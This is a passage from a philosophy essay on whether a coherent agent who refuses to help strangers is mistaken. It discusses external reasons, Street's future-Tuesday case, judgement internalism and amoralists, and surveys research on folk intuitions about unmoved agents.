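The proof also would not show that the moral claim is true. Gewirth presented his argument as showing what agents must accept from their own point of view, and a claim they must accept could still be false. For example, nobody can coherently believe "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", although this is true of anyone who hasn't noticed the rain.

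The refuser would still need a reason to accept act utilitarianism in particular, since Gewirth, Korsgaard, Markovits and Smith all argue for some other kind of morality. Even a perfect proof that rejecting morality is incoherent might not explain what most people think is wrong with the refuser's choice. If the strangers have a complaint against the refuser, it is that the refuser left them ill when it could easily have helped. They would have the same complaint if its attitudes were perfectly coherent.

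## The view that the agent is coherent but mistaken

The strangers' complaint against the refuser is about their illness. Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Worsnip think this complaint can be correct even if the refuser's attitudes don't contradict each other. On their view, the fact that the treatment would make the strangers well is a reason for the refuser to pay for it, whatever the refuser wants. The refuser's beliefs, desires and plans may all be coherent, and it may still be wrong about what to do.

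Defenders of this view must show that external reasons exist and that an agent who ignores them is making a mistake, even if its attitudes are fully coherent.

### Reasons that do not depend on desires

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argues that desires by themselves rarely give people reasons. He discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't mind silence, so it is hard to see how his urge gives him any reason to turn on a radio. Someone who wants to hear the news does have a reason to turn one on, but Scanlon would say that this reason comes from whatever makes the news worth hearing.

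This approach can also explain why Ronnie, who loves dancing, has a reason to go to the party and Bradley does not. Ronnie would enjoy himself there, and enjoyment is worth having for anyone who can get it. A Humean can reply that enjoying something consists partly in wanting it to continue, so Ronnie's reason still depends partly on a desire.

Parfit went further than Scanlon. In *Reasons and Motivation* (1997), Parfit concluded that we "should regard all reasons as external". One of his later arguments, from *On What Matters* (2011), concerns agony:

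1. Everyone has a reason to avoid agony in the future.
2. If all reasons depend on present desires, a person has no reason to avoid future agony when avoiding it would serve none of the desires they would have after informed and careful deliberation.
3. Such a person is possible.
4. So not all reasons depend on present desires.

A subjectivist, who thinks all reasons depend on desires, might answer that people in agony always want it to stop, and that this future desire gives them a reason now. But then a person can have a reason that none of their present desires supports, which most subjectivists deny. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons*, notes that Parfit counted the difficulty of accounting for future reasons among the main weaknesses of subjectivism.

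Parfit's first premise is an intuition, and a determined subjectivist can reject it. Huemer (2013), in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, tries to begin from something subjectivists already accept, which is that they might be wrong. His argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose that knowing a claim to be true would give you a reason to do something, and that knowing it to be false would give you no reason against doing it. Then if you have some reason to believe the claim, you have a reason to do the thing.
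2. If you knew that torturing babies for fun was objectively wrong, you would have a reason not to do it.
3. If you knew that it was not objectively wrong, this would give you no reason to do it.
4. You have some reason to believe that it is objectively wrong, since nobody has conclusively refuted the view that some acts are.
5. So you have a reason not to torture babies for fun.

None of these premises is about what you want, so Huemer concludes that the reason does not depend on your desires. If he is right, the refuser almost certainly has a reason to give its money away. It can't name a flaw in act utilitarianism, so it should think the theory has some chance of being true. And if the theory is false, that alone is not a reason to keep the money.

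A Humean will probably reject the first step. One of Huemer's illustrations is Anne, who has a reason to buy a lottery ticket because it might win, but Anne presumably wants the prize. Huemer regards the first step as a general principle of rationality, like the principle that preferences should be transitive. But anyone who accepts it in such a general form already accepts most of what Huemer wanted to prove, namely that a rational agent must give some weight to the possibility of acting wrongly, whether or not it cares about doing so.

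Worsnip argues that the burden of proof falls on people who accept moral requirements but deny that these give everyone reasons. They already believe that an act can be wrong for someone whatever that person wants, so they can't call reasons mysterious for applying in the same way. They need to explain why reasons are different, as Williams tried to do. Worsnip argues that nobody has succeeded, partly by charging that Foot and Williams equivocate on "irrational." His argument doesn't apply to Joyce, who denies that there are moral requirements as well.

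### The flat-earther and the meat-eater

Worsnip supports his view with an analogy between action and belief. He imagines a man who believes that the earth is flat. The man knows that scientists unanimously disagree, but he thinks they are all part of a conspiracy. His beliefs are coherent, but they are irrational in the substantive sense because his evidence decisively supports believing that the earth is not flat. Epistemologists don't usually withdraw this criticism when they learn that a conspiracy theorist has an elaborate and consistent story.

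Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Ben, the conscientious meat-eater, knows about the suffering but thinks that it carries little moral weight. Like the flat-earther, he knows a fact that is a decisive reason but doesn't recognise it as one. Worsnip thinks that Ben is coherent because he doesn't recognise the reason, but that he is still substantively irrational. He says the same of an amoralist who agrees that eating meat is wrong but denies that this is a decisive reason to stop. Worsnip makes an exception for blameless ignorance, but the refuser probably doesn't qualify, since it has heard all the arguments.

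Internalists can resist the analogy in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They can say that reasons for belief also depend on desires, perhaps because everyone who forms beliefs has something like a desire for truth. Or they can say that belief and action have different aims, so a belief fails when it is false, while an action fails when it doesn't satisfy the agent's desires.

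The first reply came up in *Debate: Morality is Objective*, an online discussion from 2025. One participant argued that people ought to follow their evidence only because they want accurate beliefs, and that standards for belief no more prove that there is one true morality than the rules of chess prove that there is one true game. Another asked whether this also applied to predictions about emeralds. Call an emerald "grue" if someone first examines it before tomorrow and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that those first examined tomorrow or later will be blue, and this seems true whatever one's goals are. The first participant agreed that there are facts about which beliefs are reasonable given the evidence, but thought that morality was different.

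The second reply is stronger, though it assumes an account of action that Worsnip would reject. His two examples also differ in an important practical way. The flat-earther has to explain away eclipses, flight times and photographs from space, and each explanation makes his view less plausible. A meat-eater who gives animal suffering no weight may never observe anything that conflicts with his view. This doesn't show that he is right, but we can confirm the flat-earther's mistake independently and have no comparable way to confirm the meat-eater's. Worsnip's analogy establishes that a coherent agent can fail to respond to reasons if they exist, but it does less to show that they exist.

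The comparison may also be unfair to a refuser that disbelieves act utilitarianism. The evidence that the earth is round is overwhelming, whereas the surgeon case is some evidence that act utilitarianism is false. The evidence might therefore support the refuser's disbelief, even if the refuser cannot say why.

### Lord and Kiesewetter on who counts as irrational

Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter both explain rationality as responding correctly to reasons, but neither would call the meat-eater irrational. Worsnip discusses their views in detail because he agrees with them on so much.

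Lord (2018) thinks that rationality only requires people to respond to reasons they "possess". To possess a reason, a person must be in a position to know the relevant fact, so a diner who cannot know that the fish contains salmonella does not possess that reason to avoid eating it. The person must also know how to use the fact as a reason, which Lord thinks requires being at least somewhat disposed to act on it. An amoralist who knows that animals suffer but has no tendency to eat less meat because of it lacks this know-how. Lord concludes that the amoralist is not irrational, though he adds that we can still speak harshly to him or lock him up.

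Worsnip replies that the second condition would also excuse the flat-earther. A committed conspiracy theorist has no tendency to believe that the earth is round when scientists tell him so, and their testimony may even make him more confident that it is flat. So he does not possess their testimony as a reason, and on Lord's account he is not irrational to ignore it. If even he must have some faint disposition to believe experts, then most immoral people will have faint moral dispositions too, and Lord's condition won't excuse them either. Worsnip also finds it odd that the condition excuses people who have no disposition to respond to a reason but condemns those who have one and fail to use it, since the first group seems, if anything, worse off.

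Kiesewetter (2017) thinks that rationality requires people to respond to all the reasons their evidence gives them, but that failing to do so is not enough to make them irrational. They are irrational only if their attitudes guarantee such a failure, meaning that no possible evidence could give them good reasons for all of those attitudes together. By this standard, it is irrational to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, but it is not irrational to intend to eat meat, because there could be a world where eating meat caused no suffering.

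Worsnip objects that there could also be a world where the evidence supported believing that the earth is flat, so Kiesewetter can't call the flat-earther irrational either. Kiesewetter's standard may also condemn some immoral intentions after all, since plausibly no possible evidence could support torturing babies for fun. Another of Worsnip's examples assumes that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, and that moral reasons always outweigh other reasons. On Kiesewetter's account, intending to start a nuclear war is then not irrational, because a war that would be catastrophic in the actual world would do more good than harm in some possible world. But intending to choose a relative's slightly smaller happiness over a stranger's slightly greater happiness is irrational, because that choice is wrong in every possible world. Worsnip calls this combination of verdicts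 perverse. If "irrational" sounds too harsh for small failures, he suggests, we can say that irrationality comes in degrees, or begins above some threshold.

These objections are persuasive, but much of the dispute is about when to use the word "irrational". Lord and Kiesewetter both believe there can be reasons that the refuser fails to respond to, so either could say the refuser makes a serious mistake by going on holiday. Street denies this, and her disagreement with Parfit is harder to settle.

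### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Kiesewetter does regard one strange set of desires as irrational by itself. It belongs to a man Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons*, who cares about the pleasure and pain he will feel on any future day except a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone, but because he doesn't care about it beforehand, he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar, and he has no theory that would make sense of his indifference.

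Parfit thought this preference irrational. If he was right, a desire can be mistaken even when it doesn't rest on a false belief, and Hume's standard is too lenient. The refuser's indifference to strangers might then be mistaken in the same way. But showing this would take a further argument, since an egoist can agree that we all have reason to care about our own future pain but deny that we have any reason to care about other people's. The opening post of *Debate: Morality is Objective* offers a quick argument: if I have a reason to prevent my own suffering, then suffering is bad, so I have a moral reason to prevent it. The egoist will answer that my having this reason shows only that my suffering is bad for me.

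Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that Parfit's man seems irrational only because Parfit describes him so briefly. Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story, as Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the operation, and on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to escape. On Monday he therefore has to make sure he can't cancel the appointment on Tuesday, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Monday's choice may then look wrong because it is cruel to the person who wakes up on Tuesday.

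In the other version the man, whom Street calls Indy, has the same preferences all week, so he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain either in advance or when it arrives. Perhaps his species evolved a weekly cycle of detachment. On Tuesdays he feels pain the way a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals, calmly and without suffering from it in the ordinary way. Street thinks that once we imagine this in detail, we'll see that Indy is very unlike us but isn't making a mistake.

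Street takes the same view of other "ideally coherent eccentrics", including Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who aims only at making other people suffer. Gibbard's Caligula knows exactly what his victims feel and has no desire that cruelty would frustrate. The historical emperor presumably also wanted to be admired and to stay alive, so he had reasons to be less cruel. Street concludes that Gibbard's Caligula is not mistaken about his reasons. Everyone else can still have excellent reasons to stop him, because their values are different.

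Chappell argues that Street has changed Parfit's example. Suppose someone locks Indy in a dungeon where he can't tell what day it is. One morning he notices that his aches no longer bother him, and he infers that it must be Tuesday. His indifference therefore comes before his belief about the day. He is indifferent to a special kind of pain, which happens to occur on Tuesdays and feels different from pain on other days. Almost anyone might prefer that kind of pain. Parfit's man is supposed to disregard pain simply because it falls on a Tuesday, even though pain feels the same every day.

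To separate the two, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy may choose between two options:

1. On Tuesday the machine gives him an experience of intense suffering. It also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, or otherwise prevents his usual detachment.
2. On Wednesday the machine gives him an experience of moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and he isn't an example of what Parfit had in mind. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable. Street made him seem reasonable by supposing that he wouldn't really suffer, and in this case he would.

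Chappell seems right about what Parfit's example requires. But Street can say that an agent who coherently prefers the intense suffering still isn't mistaken, and that we find this hard to believe only because we can't help imagining ourselves in the machine. Chappell's argument doesn't refute this answer, but it does remove its main attraction. Street's answer never had that attraction in Caligula's case, because his victims suffer in the ordinary way no matter how fully we describe him.

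### What each side has to accept

If Street is right, a fully coherent agent can choose agony over mild discomfort for no further reason and not be mistaken. Caligula can have most reason to torture people, and a sufficiently indifferent refuser can have no reason to help the strangers. Street can call them horrifying and recommend defending ourselves against them, but she cannot say that they have overlooked a reason to act differently.

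If Parfit is right, there are truths about what matters that an agent could miss forever, even if it knew all the other facts and had no conflicts among its attitudes. That raises the question of how humans know they are not the eccentrics. Indy might find it bizarre that we care about pain on Tuesdays. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argued that natural selection has heavily influenced what people value. If it did so without regard to independent truths about value, people could have ended up valuing the right things only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative, that selection favoured people who grasped those truths, is a biological claim that needs defending, and there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who cared about avoiding injury and looking after their children left more descendants, whether or not these things really mattered.

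*Debate: Morality is Objective* answers in its opening post that evolution made people intelligent, and that they then worked out moral truths as they worked out mathematical ones. For example, many people believe that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. It is hard to see how this belief helped anyone reproduce. The reply is more convincing for abstract principles like this one than for the claim that pain matters. We would expect natural selection to produce creatures that strongly dislike pain, and Parfit's argument about agony relies on that attitude.

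A further difficulty would remain even if people did know what they had reason to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that factual knowledge of what we ought to do does not settle what to do. The refuser might agree that it has an external reason to help the strangers and then ask whether to act on it. Parfit would say that nothing is left to ask, because a decisive reason to do something already answers the question of what to do. Someone who doubts that there are such reasons will think that Parfit has built the answer into the word "reason".

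### Reasons that an agent cannot come to see

Someone might insist that the refuser has a reason to help the strangers, even though no argument could ever lead it to see this. Williams dismissed this kind of insistence as "bluff". Once the speaker admits that no deliberation could bring the refuser to agree, the claim seems empty.

Scanlon argues that calling someone cruel or inconsiderate means saying that he fails to respond to certain considerations, such as another person's pain. If this failure is a fault in him, Scanlon says, those considerations must be reasons for him, because otherwise there would be nothing wrong with ignoring them. Williams could reply that it is a fault by our standards and need not be a failure to recognize a reason, just as a wolf that eats lambs is dangerous to them without overlooking a reason to spare them.

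Williams also tried to explain why people keep saying such things to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that blame can create the reason it seems to presuppose. A selfish man who wants other people's respect gains a reason to behave better once they make clear they will blame him if he doesn't. This works only on people who want to be respected, so it might not work on the refuser.

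In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), John McDowell discusses how ethical reasons can leave some people unmoved, and denies that people must be able to reach external reasons through argument. Williams had argued that if Owen Wingrave has an external reason to join the army, correct deliberation must be able to lead him to the motive for joining. McDowell accepts that someone who comes to see an external reason comes to see the matter correctly, but he denies that they must get there by reasoning correctly from where they started. He calls the change "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly" (quoted in Cadilha 2019, *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*). He thinks some people might need something like a conversion.

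A listener who hears only noise in a twelve-tone piece (a kind of modern music without a home key) will not learn to enjoy it from a proof, but years of listening might change what he hears. He could then say that there had been something in the music all along. McDowell thinks that a good upbringing similarly changes what a person sees in ethics. Someone who has had one and finds a dropped wallet sees that its owner's loss is a reason to return it, while someone who hasn't may know all the same facts and not see the reason. The refuser might therefore master every argument for act utilitarianism and still be unable to see the reasons those arguments are about.

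Cadilha objects that McDowell offers no independent test of whether someone's upbringing was good, because he thinks the right view of a situation is the one a virtuous person would take. Whether people can see their reasons then seems to be a matter of luck. Cadilha adds that when two traditions disagree, members of each can say that the other has failed to teach people to see their reasons. Recruits to a violent cult may also feel that they have undergone a conversion and can now see what they had missed.

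McDowell accepts that nobody can check their ethical outlook from a standpoint outside it, and that "we have only our own lights to go on". He thinks people can still criticise parts of their outlook by relying on other parts. Scientists can criticise their beliefs in the same way, but they can also test them against new observations. McDowell can therefore reply to the cult that its members may be ignoring facts or contradicting their other convictions, but he has much less to say against a cult whose outlook is fully coherent.

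His account does show that the charge of emptiness goes too far. Telling the flat-earther that he has good reason to believe the earth is round is meaningful even though nobody can persuade him, and telling the refuser that it has a reason to help may be equally meaningful. But the claim about the refuser would be empty if "reason" meant only "whatever would move a virtuous person" and "virtuous" meant only "moved by all the reasons there are". McDowell avoids this circle by describing what virtuous people notice, such as how losing a wallet affects its owner, though the description won't convince anyone who doubts that these things are reasons.

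### Some reason and decisive reason

Worsnip argues for Authority, the view that there is always some reason to do what morality requires. He deliberately leaves open whether moral considerations always outweigh others, so his conclusion alone does not show that the refuser was wrong to book its holiday. A critic also has to show that the strangers' treatment matters more than the holiday.

Philosophers sometimes try to find decisive reasons for immoral acts in the agent's own goals. Villanelle, the television assassin, is set on the most violent killing possible, so it would be irrational of her not to intend to use the cleaver. This may seem to show that she has a decisive reason to use it. Worsnip replies that failing to intend this would only make her incoherent, and that she could avoid the incoherence just as well by giving up the murder.

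Parfit's later work suggests a better argument. In *On What Matters*, he held that when one act would be best from an impartial point of view and another would be best for the agent, the agent often has sufficient reason to do either. He thought these two kinds of reasons are only roughly comparable. Suppose the refuser and a stranger will each die without a drug, and the refuser owns a single dose.

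1. The refuser has sufficient reason to keep the dose and sufficient reason to give it away.
2. Because these reasons are only roughly comparable, a slight improvement on one side does not make the reasons on that side decisive. If the stranger would live a month longer than the refuser would, the refuser still has sufficient reason to keep the dose.
3. If everything else is equal, that extra month makes giving the dose away the act that produces the most well-being. So act utilitarianism requires the refuser to give it away.
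4. If act utilitarianism is true, the refuser therefore has sufficient reason to do something wrong.

Smith thinks that competing reasons can never outweigh a moral requirement, so he could instead take the example to show that keeping the dose isn't wrong, and therefore that act utilitarianism is false. Worsnip also notes that in the most plausible cases where moral considerations are outweighed, it sounds unnatural to call the act immoral, and that the act seems more like falling short of the moral ideal.

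Smith faces a harder case when the act seems wrong on almost any theory. Suppose the dose belongs to the stranger, and the refuser steals it. Most people would call this wrong, because the stranger owns the drug and needs it just as much. But some of them might hesitate to say that the refuser had decisive reason to leave the drug alone and die. If they are right to hesitate, Supremacy is false, though Authority could still be true.

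The holiday is much harder to justify than keeping the drug. Rough comparability means small differences between the two sides may not matter, but a fortnight by the sea is worth far less than curing several people of a serious illness. If there are external reasons to help strangers, the refuser probably has a decisive one to give away its first thousand pounds. Its reasons for keeping money would grow stronger as it gave away more, until it had to choose between helping another stranger and keeping its own home. An act utilitarian would still require it to give whenever the money did more good elsewhere, but by then it might have sufficient reason to refuse.

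## Whether an agent can accept a moral judgement and not be moved by it

An indifferent refuser might say that act utilitarianism is true, that its holiday is therefore wrong, and that it doesn't care. Judgement internalists doubt that anyone could sincerely say all of this, because they think moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Externalists deny this necessary connection, so they think the refuser's position is possible.

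The dispute is partly about what moral judgements are. On the Humean theory of motivation, still the dominant view according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If moral judgements always motivate and beliefs alone never do, it seems moral judgements are not beliefs. Noncognitivists accept this conclusion and think judging an act wrong is more like wanting people not to do it. To them, "My holiday is wrong and I don't care" sounds rather like "I object to my holiday and I don't mind it." Other internalists think moral judgements are beliefs, and either reject the Humean theory or weaken the claim that moral judgements always motivate.

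### Versions of judgement internalism

On the strongest version, anyone who judges an act wrong has a motive against it that overrides all their other motives. J. L. Mackie found this idea in Plato, who thought that philosopher-kings could safely have unchecked power because knowing the good would make them pursue it. If this were true, a refuser that booked the holiday could not really think the booking was wrong, however guilty it felt. Contemporary philosophers reject this version, which would make it impossible to give in to temptation.

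Weak internalists hold that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it, though other desires can outweigh that motivation. If an agent accepts that it ought to cancel its booking but refuses to, they doubt its sincerity only if it has no motivation at all to cancel.

Conditional internalists hold that a moral judgement necessarily motivates a person who meets some further condition. Michael Smith takes the condition to be practical rationality, so anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Others take it to be psychological normality. Under either condition, a person with severe depression can judge an act right without being motivated to do it.

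Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, also describe communal internalism, the view that people can make moral judgements only if they belong to a society where such judgements generally come with motivation. On this view, a refuser that was never moved by morality could still judge its holiday wrong, as long as it lived among people who were usually moved by their moral judgements.

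The conditional version is the easiest to defend against counterexamples, but it can become trivial. If the condition were only that nothing is stopping the judgement from motivating the person, conditional internalists would just be saying that moral judgements motivate people except when they don't. Strandberg and Björklund doubt that any single condition covers all the states philosophers want to exclude, such as apathy, addiction and depression, without merely listing them.

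### The case for a necessary connection

In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich illustrates the appeal of internalism with an example. Shortly before the polls close, you convince a friend that he morally ought to vote. He thanks you for settling the matter and says he is going home to bed. When you ask whether he will vote first, he says he knows he ought to, but doesn't see why that gives him any motive to do so. Most people would be baffled. In *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues likewise observe that we tend to doubt the sincerity of people who condemn eating meat but show no inclination to avoid it.

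Externalists can explain these doubts without assuming a necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. If a man says that the ice on a lake is dangerously thin and then strolls across it, we doubt that he believes what he said. The belief that ice is thin doesn't necessarily motivate anyone, but we expect it to keep him off the lake because nearly everyone wants to stay alive. Nearly everyone also wants to avoid doing wrong, so we have similar doubts about someone who makes a moral judgement and isn't moved by it.

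Internalists also need to explain why some people seem to make moral judgements and not be moved by them. R. M. Hare suggested in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that such people use moral words in "inverted commas". When they call an act wrong, they mean only that other people call that kind of act wrong. Similarly, an atheist may say that working on the Sabbath is a sin, meaning that believers consider it one.

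Some unmoved people probably do talk this way, but Hare's suggestion fits the refuser badly. Most people think it is fine to spend a thousand pounds on a holiday, so a refuser that calls its holiday wrong is not reporting common opinion. It might be reporting what act utilitarians would say. But it could also work out a verdict that no utilitarian had yet reached, or argue that utilitarians had misjudged some case, and then it would seem to be giving its own opinion.

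#### Smith's argument about changes of motive

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argues for internalism from the way people's motives follow their moral judgements. He imagines that he intends to vote for a libertarian party until someone convinces him that it would be right to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for the social democrats, and if he changed his mind again, his motivation would change too. Smith asks what explains such a reliable connection.

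Internalists can say that a rational person who judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it. Smith thinks externalists have to appeal to a separate desire, which good people have, to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. A desire for a particular thing, such as lower taxes or better hospitals, would not keep changing along with the person's judgements.

Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends and children. Someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have what he calls a moral fetish. Bernard Williams had made a similar point about a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many".

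But a desire to do what is right need not be a person's only moral desire. People can love their children directly and also want to do the right thing. The second desire is especially useful when they are unsure what is right or when their affections are failing. Ben, the conscientious meat-eater, wants to avoid doing wrong, which seems to be one of his better qualities. Svavarsdóttir adds that a desire to be moral may produce a new concern that no longer depends on it. A woman might start visiting a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to, and soon care about him for his own sake.

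These replies seem to answer the charge of fetishism. Even if they do not, Smith's argument is about good and strong-willed people, whose motives everyone expects to follow their judgements. Externalists can say that having such motives is part of what makes these people good, and that the refuser is not one of them.

### Amoralists and cynics

David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we should take seriously the challenge of the amoralist, who recognises that morality requires an act and asks "Why should I care?" He thought that internalists cannot properly answer this question because they must deny that anyone could really be in a position to ask it. He accepted that some people use moral words in inverted commas, to mean only what is conventionally considered moral. But he thought we can also imagine someone who believes a moral requirement is genuine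 and is still indifferent to it. His examples were Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic* and Uriah Heep in *David Copperfield*, whom readers can easily imagine this way.

Smith replied by comparing the amoralist to a woman who has been blind from birth and wears a machine that lets her feel the surface properties of objects. She can call things red or green as reliably as anyone else, yet one might deny that she has fully mastered colour words, because she has never seen colours. Likewise, amoralists might call every wrong act "wrong" and still not have mastered the word, because they lack the motivation that goes with it.

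Bromwich develops this reply by challenging an assumption she thinks externalists make, that amoralists understand moral judgements because they apply moral words to the right things. She uses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert, as she calls him, can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under any considerable weight, and that many of our memories of sitting on them are delusions. Albert doesn't properly understand what a sofa is, so being able to pick things out is not enough for understanding. Bromwich concludes that amoralist examples are counterexamples to internalism only for those who already accept an externalist account of understanding.

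Unlike Albert, who has bizarre beliefs about sofas, the refuser may have no bizarre beliefs about morality. It can say everything a sensible person would say about right and wrong, and differ only in what it wants. Bromwich admits that this difference matters, and that internalists must explain why a missing motive would show that the refuser has not made a genuine moral judgement. She thinks they can appeal to a further theory, such as noncognitivism or the view that moral beliefs can motivate people without a desire. Their explanation is only as convincing as that theory. So she seems right that amoralist examples can't refute internalism by themselves, but a neutral reader who finds the amoralist easy to imagine still has some reason to think that such a person is possible.

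#### Svavarsdóttir's cynic

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) argued that the burden of proof falls on internalists. In her example, Virginia has put her social position at risk to help a politically persecuted stranger. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk. Patrick says wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. When Virginia tells him that he is morally obliged to help, he readily agrees but says he still can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards.

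Patrick's behaviour has several possible explanations. He might be insincere, he might have a faint moral motive that his laziness outweighs, or he might sincerely judge that he ought to help and be completely unmoved. Weak internalists have to exclude the last explanation before they learn anything else about Patrick. Svavarsdóttir thinks that anyone who excludes a reasonable explanation in advance should give an argument for doing so.

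Bromwich replies with the case of Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and is motivated to. Internalists can say that her judgement itself motivated her, or that she also had a separate desire to be moral. According to Bromwich, externalists have to rule out the first explanation, so they bear the burden of proof in her case.

The two cases are not quite parallel, because externalists deny only that motivation *must* accompany moral judgement. Externalists who reject the Humean theory can agree that Patricia's judgement moved her by itself, and add that the same judgement might not have moved someone else. Weak internalists cannot make a similar concession about Patrick, because they claim that nobody could be as he seems to be.

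### Patients with ventromedial damage

According to the online index PhilPapers, philosophers disagree about whether amoralists are possible logically, metaphysically or under the actual laws of nature. An actual amoralist would show that they are possible in all three senses. Psychopaths are the best-known candidates, although it is disputed whether they make ordinary moral judgements. In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies proposed a different group, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps connect decisions with emotions.

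Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described one such patient, known as EVR, in 1985. He was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. Afterwards he still scored highly on intelligence tests, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a doubtful business venture and divorced twice. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him tests of moral and social reasoning, he did at least as well as people without brain damage. Most people sweat slightly when they look at emotionally disturbing pictures, but patients like EVR tend not to.

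Roskies argued that these patients still make moral judgements, since they learned moral words before their injuries and continue to use them well. She took their conduct and their missing skin responses as evidence that these judgements do not motivate them. If she was right on both points, the patients are counterexamples to weak internalism. She accepted that the brain areas involved in moral judgement normally send output to those involved in emotion, but thought that damage can break this connection and leave the judgement intact.

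Her critics have questioned both points. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine pointed out in 2008 that the tests ask about hypothetical situations, often involving other people, whereas internalism is about people's judgements of what they themselves ought to do. EVR could describe many sensible ways of handling a problem and then say that he still wouldn't know what to do. His worst decisions also seem foolish rather than wicked, which suggests that he had trouble making decisions in general, not a specific lack of moral motivation. A missing skin response to a picture also doesn't show that someone has no motive.

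There is also evidence that such patients' moral judgements are somewhat unusual. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues reported in 2007 that six people with ventromedial damage were more willing than others to approve of directly harming one person to save several. These still count as moral judgements, just as similar judgements by act utilitarians do. But the finding makes it harder to claim that the damage removes motivation without changing judgement.

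Conditional internalists can reply more simply that EVR is not practically rational or not psychologically normal. So even if Roskies is right about the patients, they are counterexamples only to unconditional internalism. The refuser, whose brain presumably works as it should, would be a better counterexample if it existed.

### What ordinary speakers say

Both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say about unmoved agents, so several researchers have asked people. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who hurts and kills people for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85% said yes.

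In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014) repeated this study word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. They also criticised the original design. The story says only that John has no emotional reaction to hurting people and doesn't care, so he may still have a weak motive not to hurt them. Participants may also say that he understands because they want to hold a murderer responsible.

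Strandberg and Björklund gave 176 people, nearly all of them students, six short scenarios, five of them about a woman called Anna. Anna watches a television programme about a famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. The researchers asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give. In the basic version, 76% said yes. The proportion was 79% both when Anna was described as mentally healthy and when she was described as deeply depressed, 60% when she was described as apathetic, and 42% when she was described as a psychopath.

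These answers count against both weak and conditional internalism. Conditional internalists would expect people to say that a depressed Anna could judge without being moved and that a healthy Anna could not, but people treated the two alike. In the sixth scenario, nobody in a whole society is motivated to help the starving, and 72% said its members could still think they were required to help. In a follow-up study, the society's members were never motivated to do anything they classed as morally required, and 81% said they could still think they were required to do it, contrary to communal internalism. The psychopath is an exception, but Strandberg and Björklund suspect that people who have not studied philosophy think psychopaths can't make moral judgements at all. Among participants who had not studied philosophy, 31 said the psychopath could judge without being moved and 58 said the psychopath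 could not, while those who had studied some philosophy were almost evenly divided.

In the main story used by Björnsson and colleagues, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she buys the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children. She classifies not buying that phone as "morally wrong" but has no desire to buy it. The researchers varied the explanation for this and asked some participants whether she *understands* that her choice is wrong and others whether she *believes* it. The table shows the percentages who said yes, in groups of 33 to 88 people.

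| Description of Anna | Understands | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels torn, then buys the phone she prefers | 85% | 80% |
| Unmoved because a personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| Unmoved because she lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| Unmoved, with no explanation | 55% | 36% |
| Unmoved, and calls acts wrong only because others do | 51% | 45% |

People were most willing to say that Anna believed her choice was wrong when she had some moral motivation, and least willing when she had none and the story didn't explain why. Björnsson and colleagues think this fits conditional internalism best, though some of the differences between neighbouring rows are not statistically significant. They also discount some of the apparently externalist answers, because 45% said that Anna believed her choice was wrong even in the last row, where she makes the kind of inverted-commas judgement that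 Hare described. So people who say that an unmoved agent "believes" something is wrong may not mean that she has made a genuine moral judgement.

A third version of their question gives externalists more support. When asked whether Anna *herself thinks* her choice is wrong, 49% said yes about the Anna who lacks empathy, but only 20% about the Anna who follows other people's usage. So about half of the participants seem to have thought that an unmoved person had a moral opinion of her own, and most of these answers are hard to explain as inverted-commas readings.

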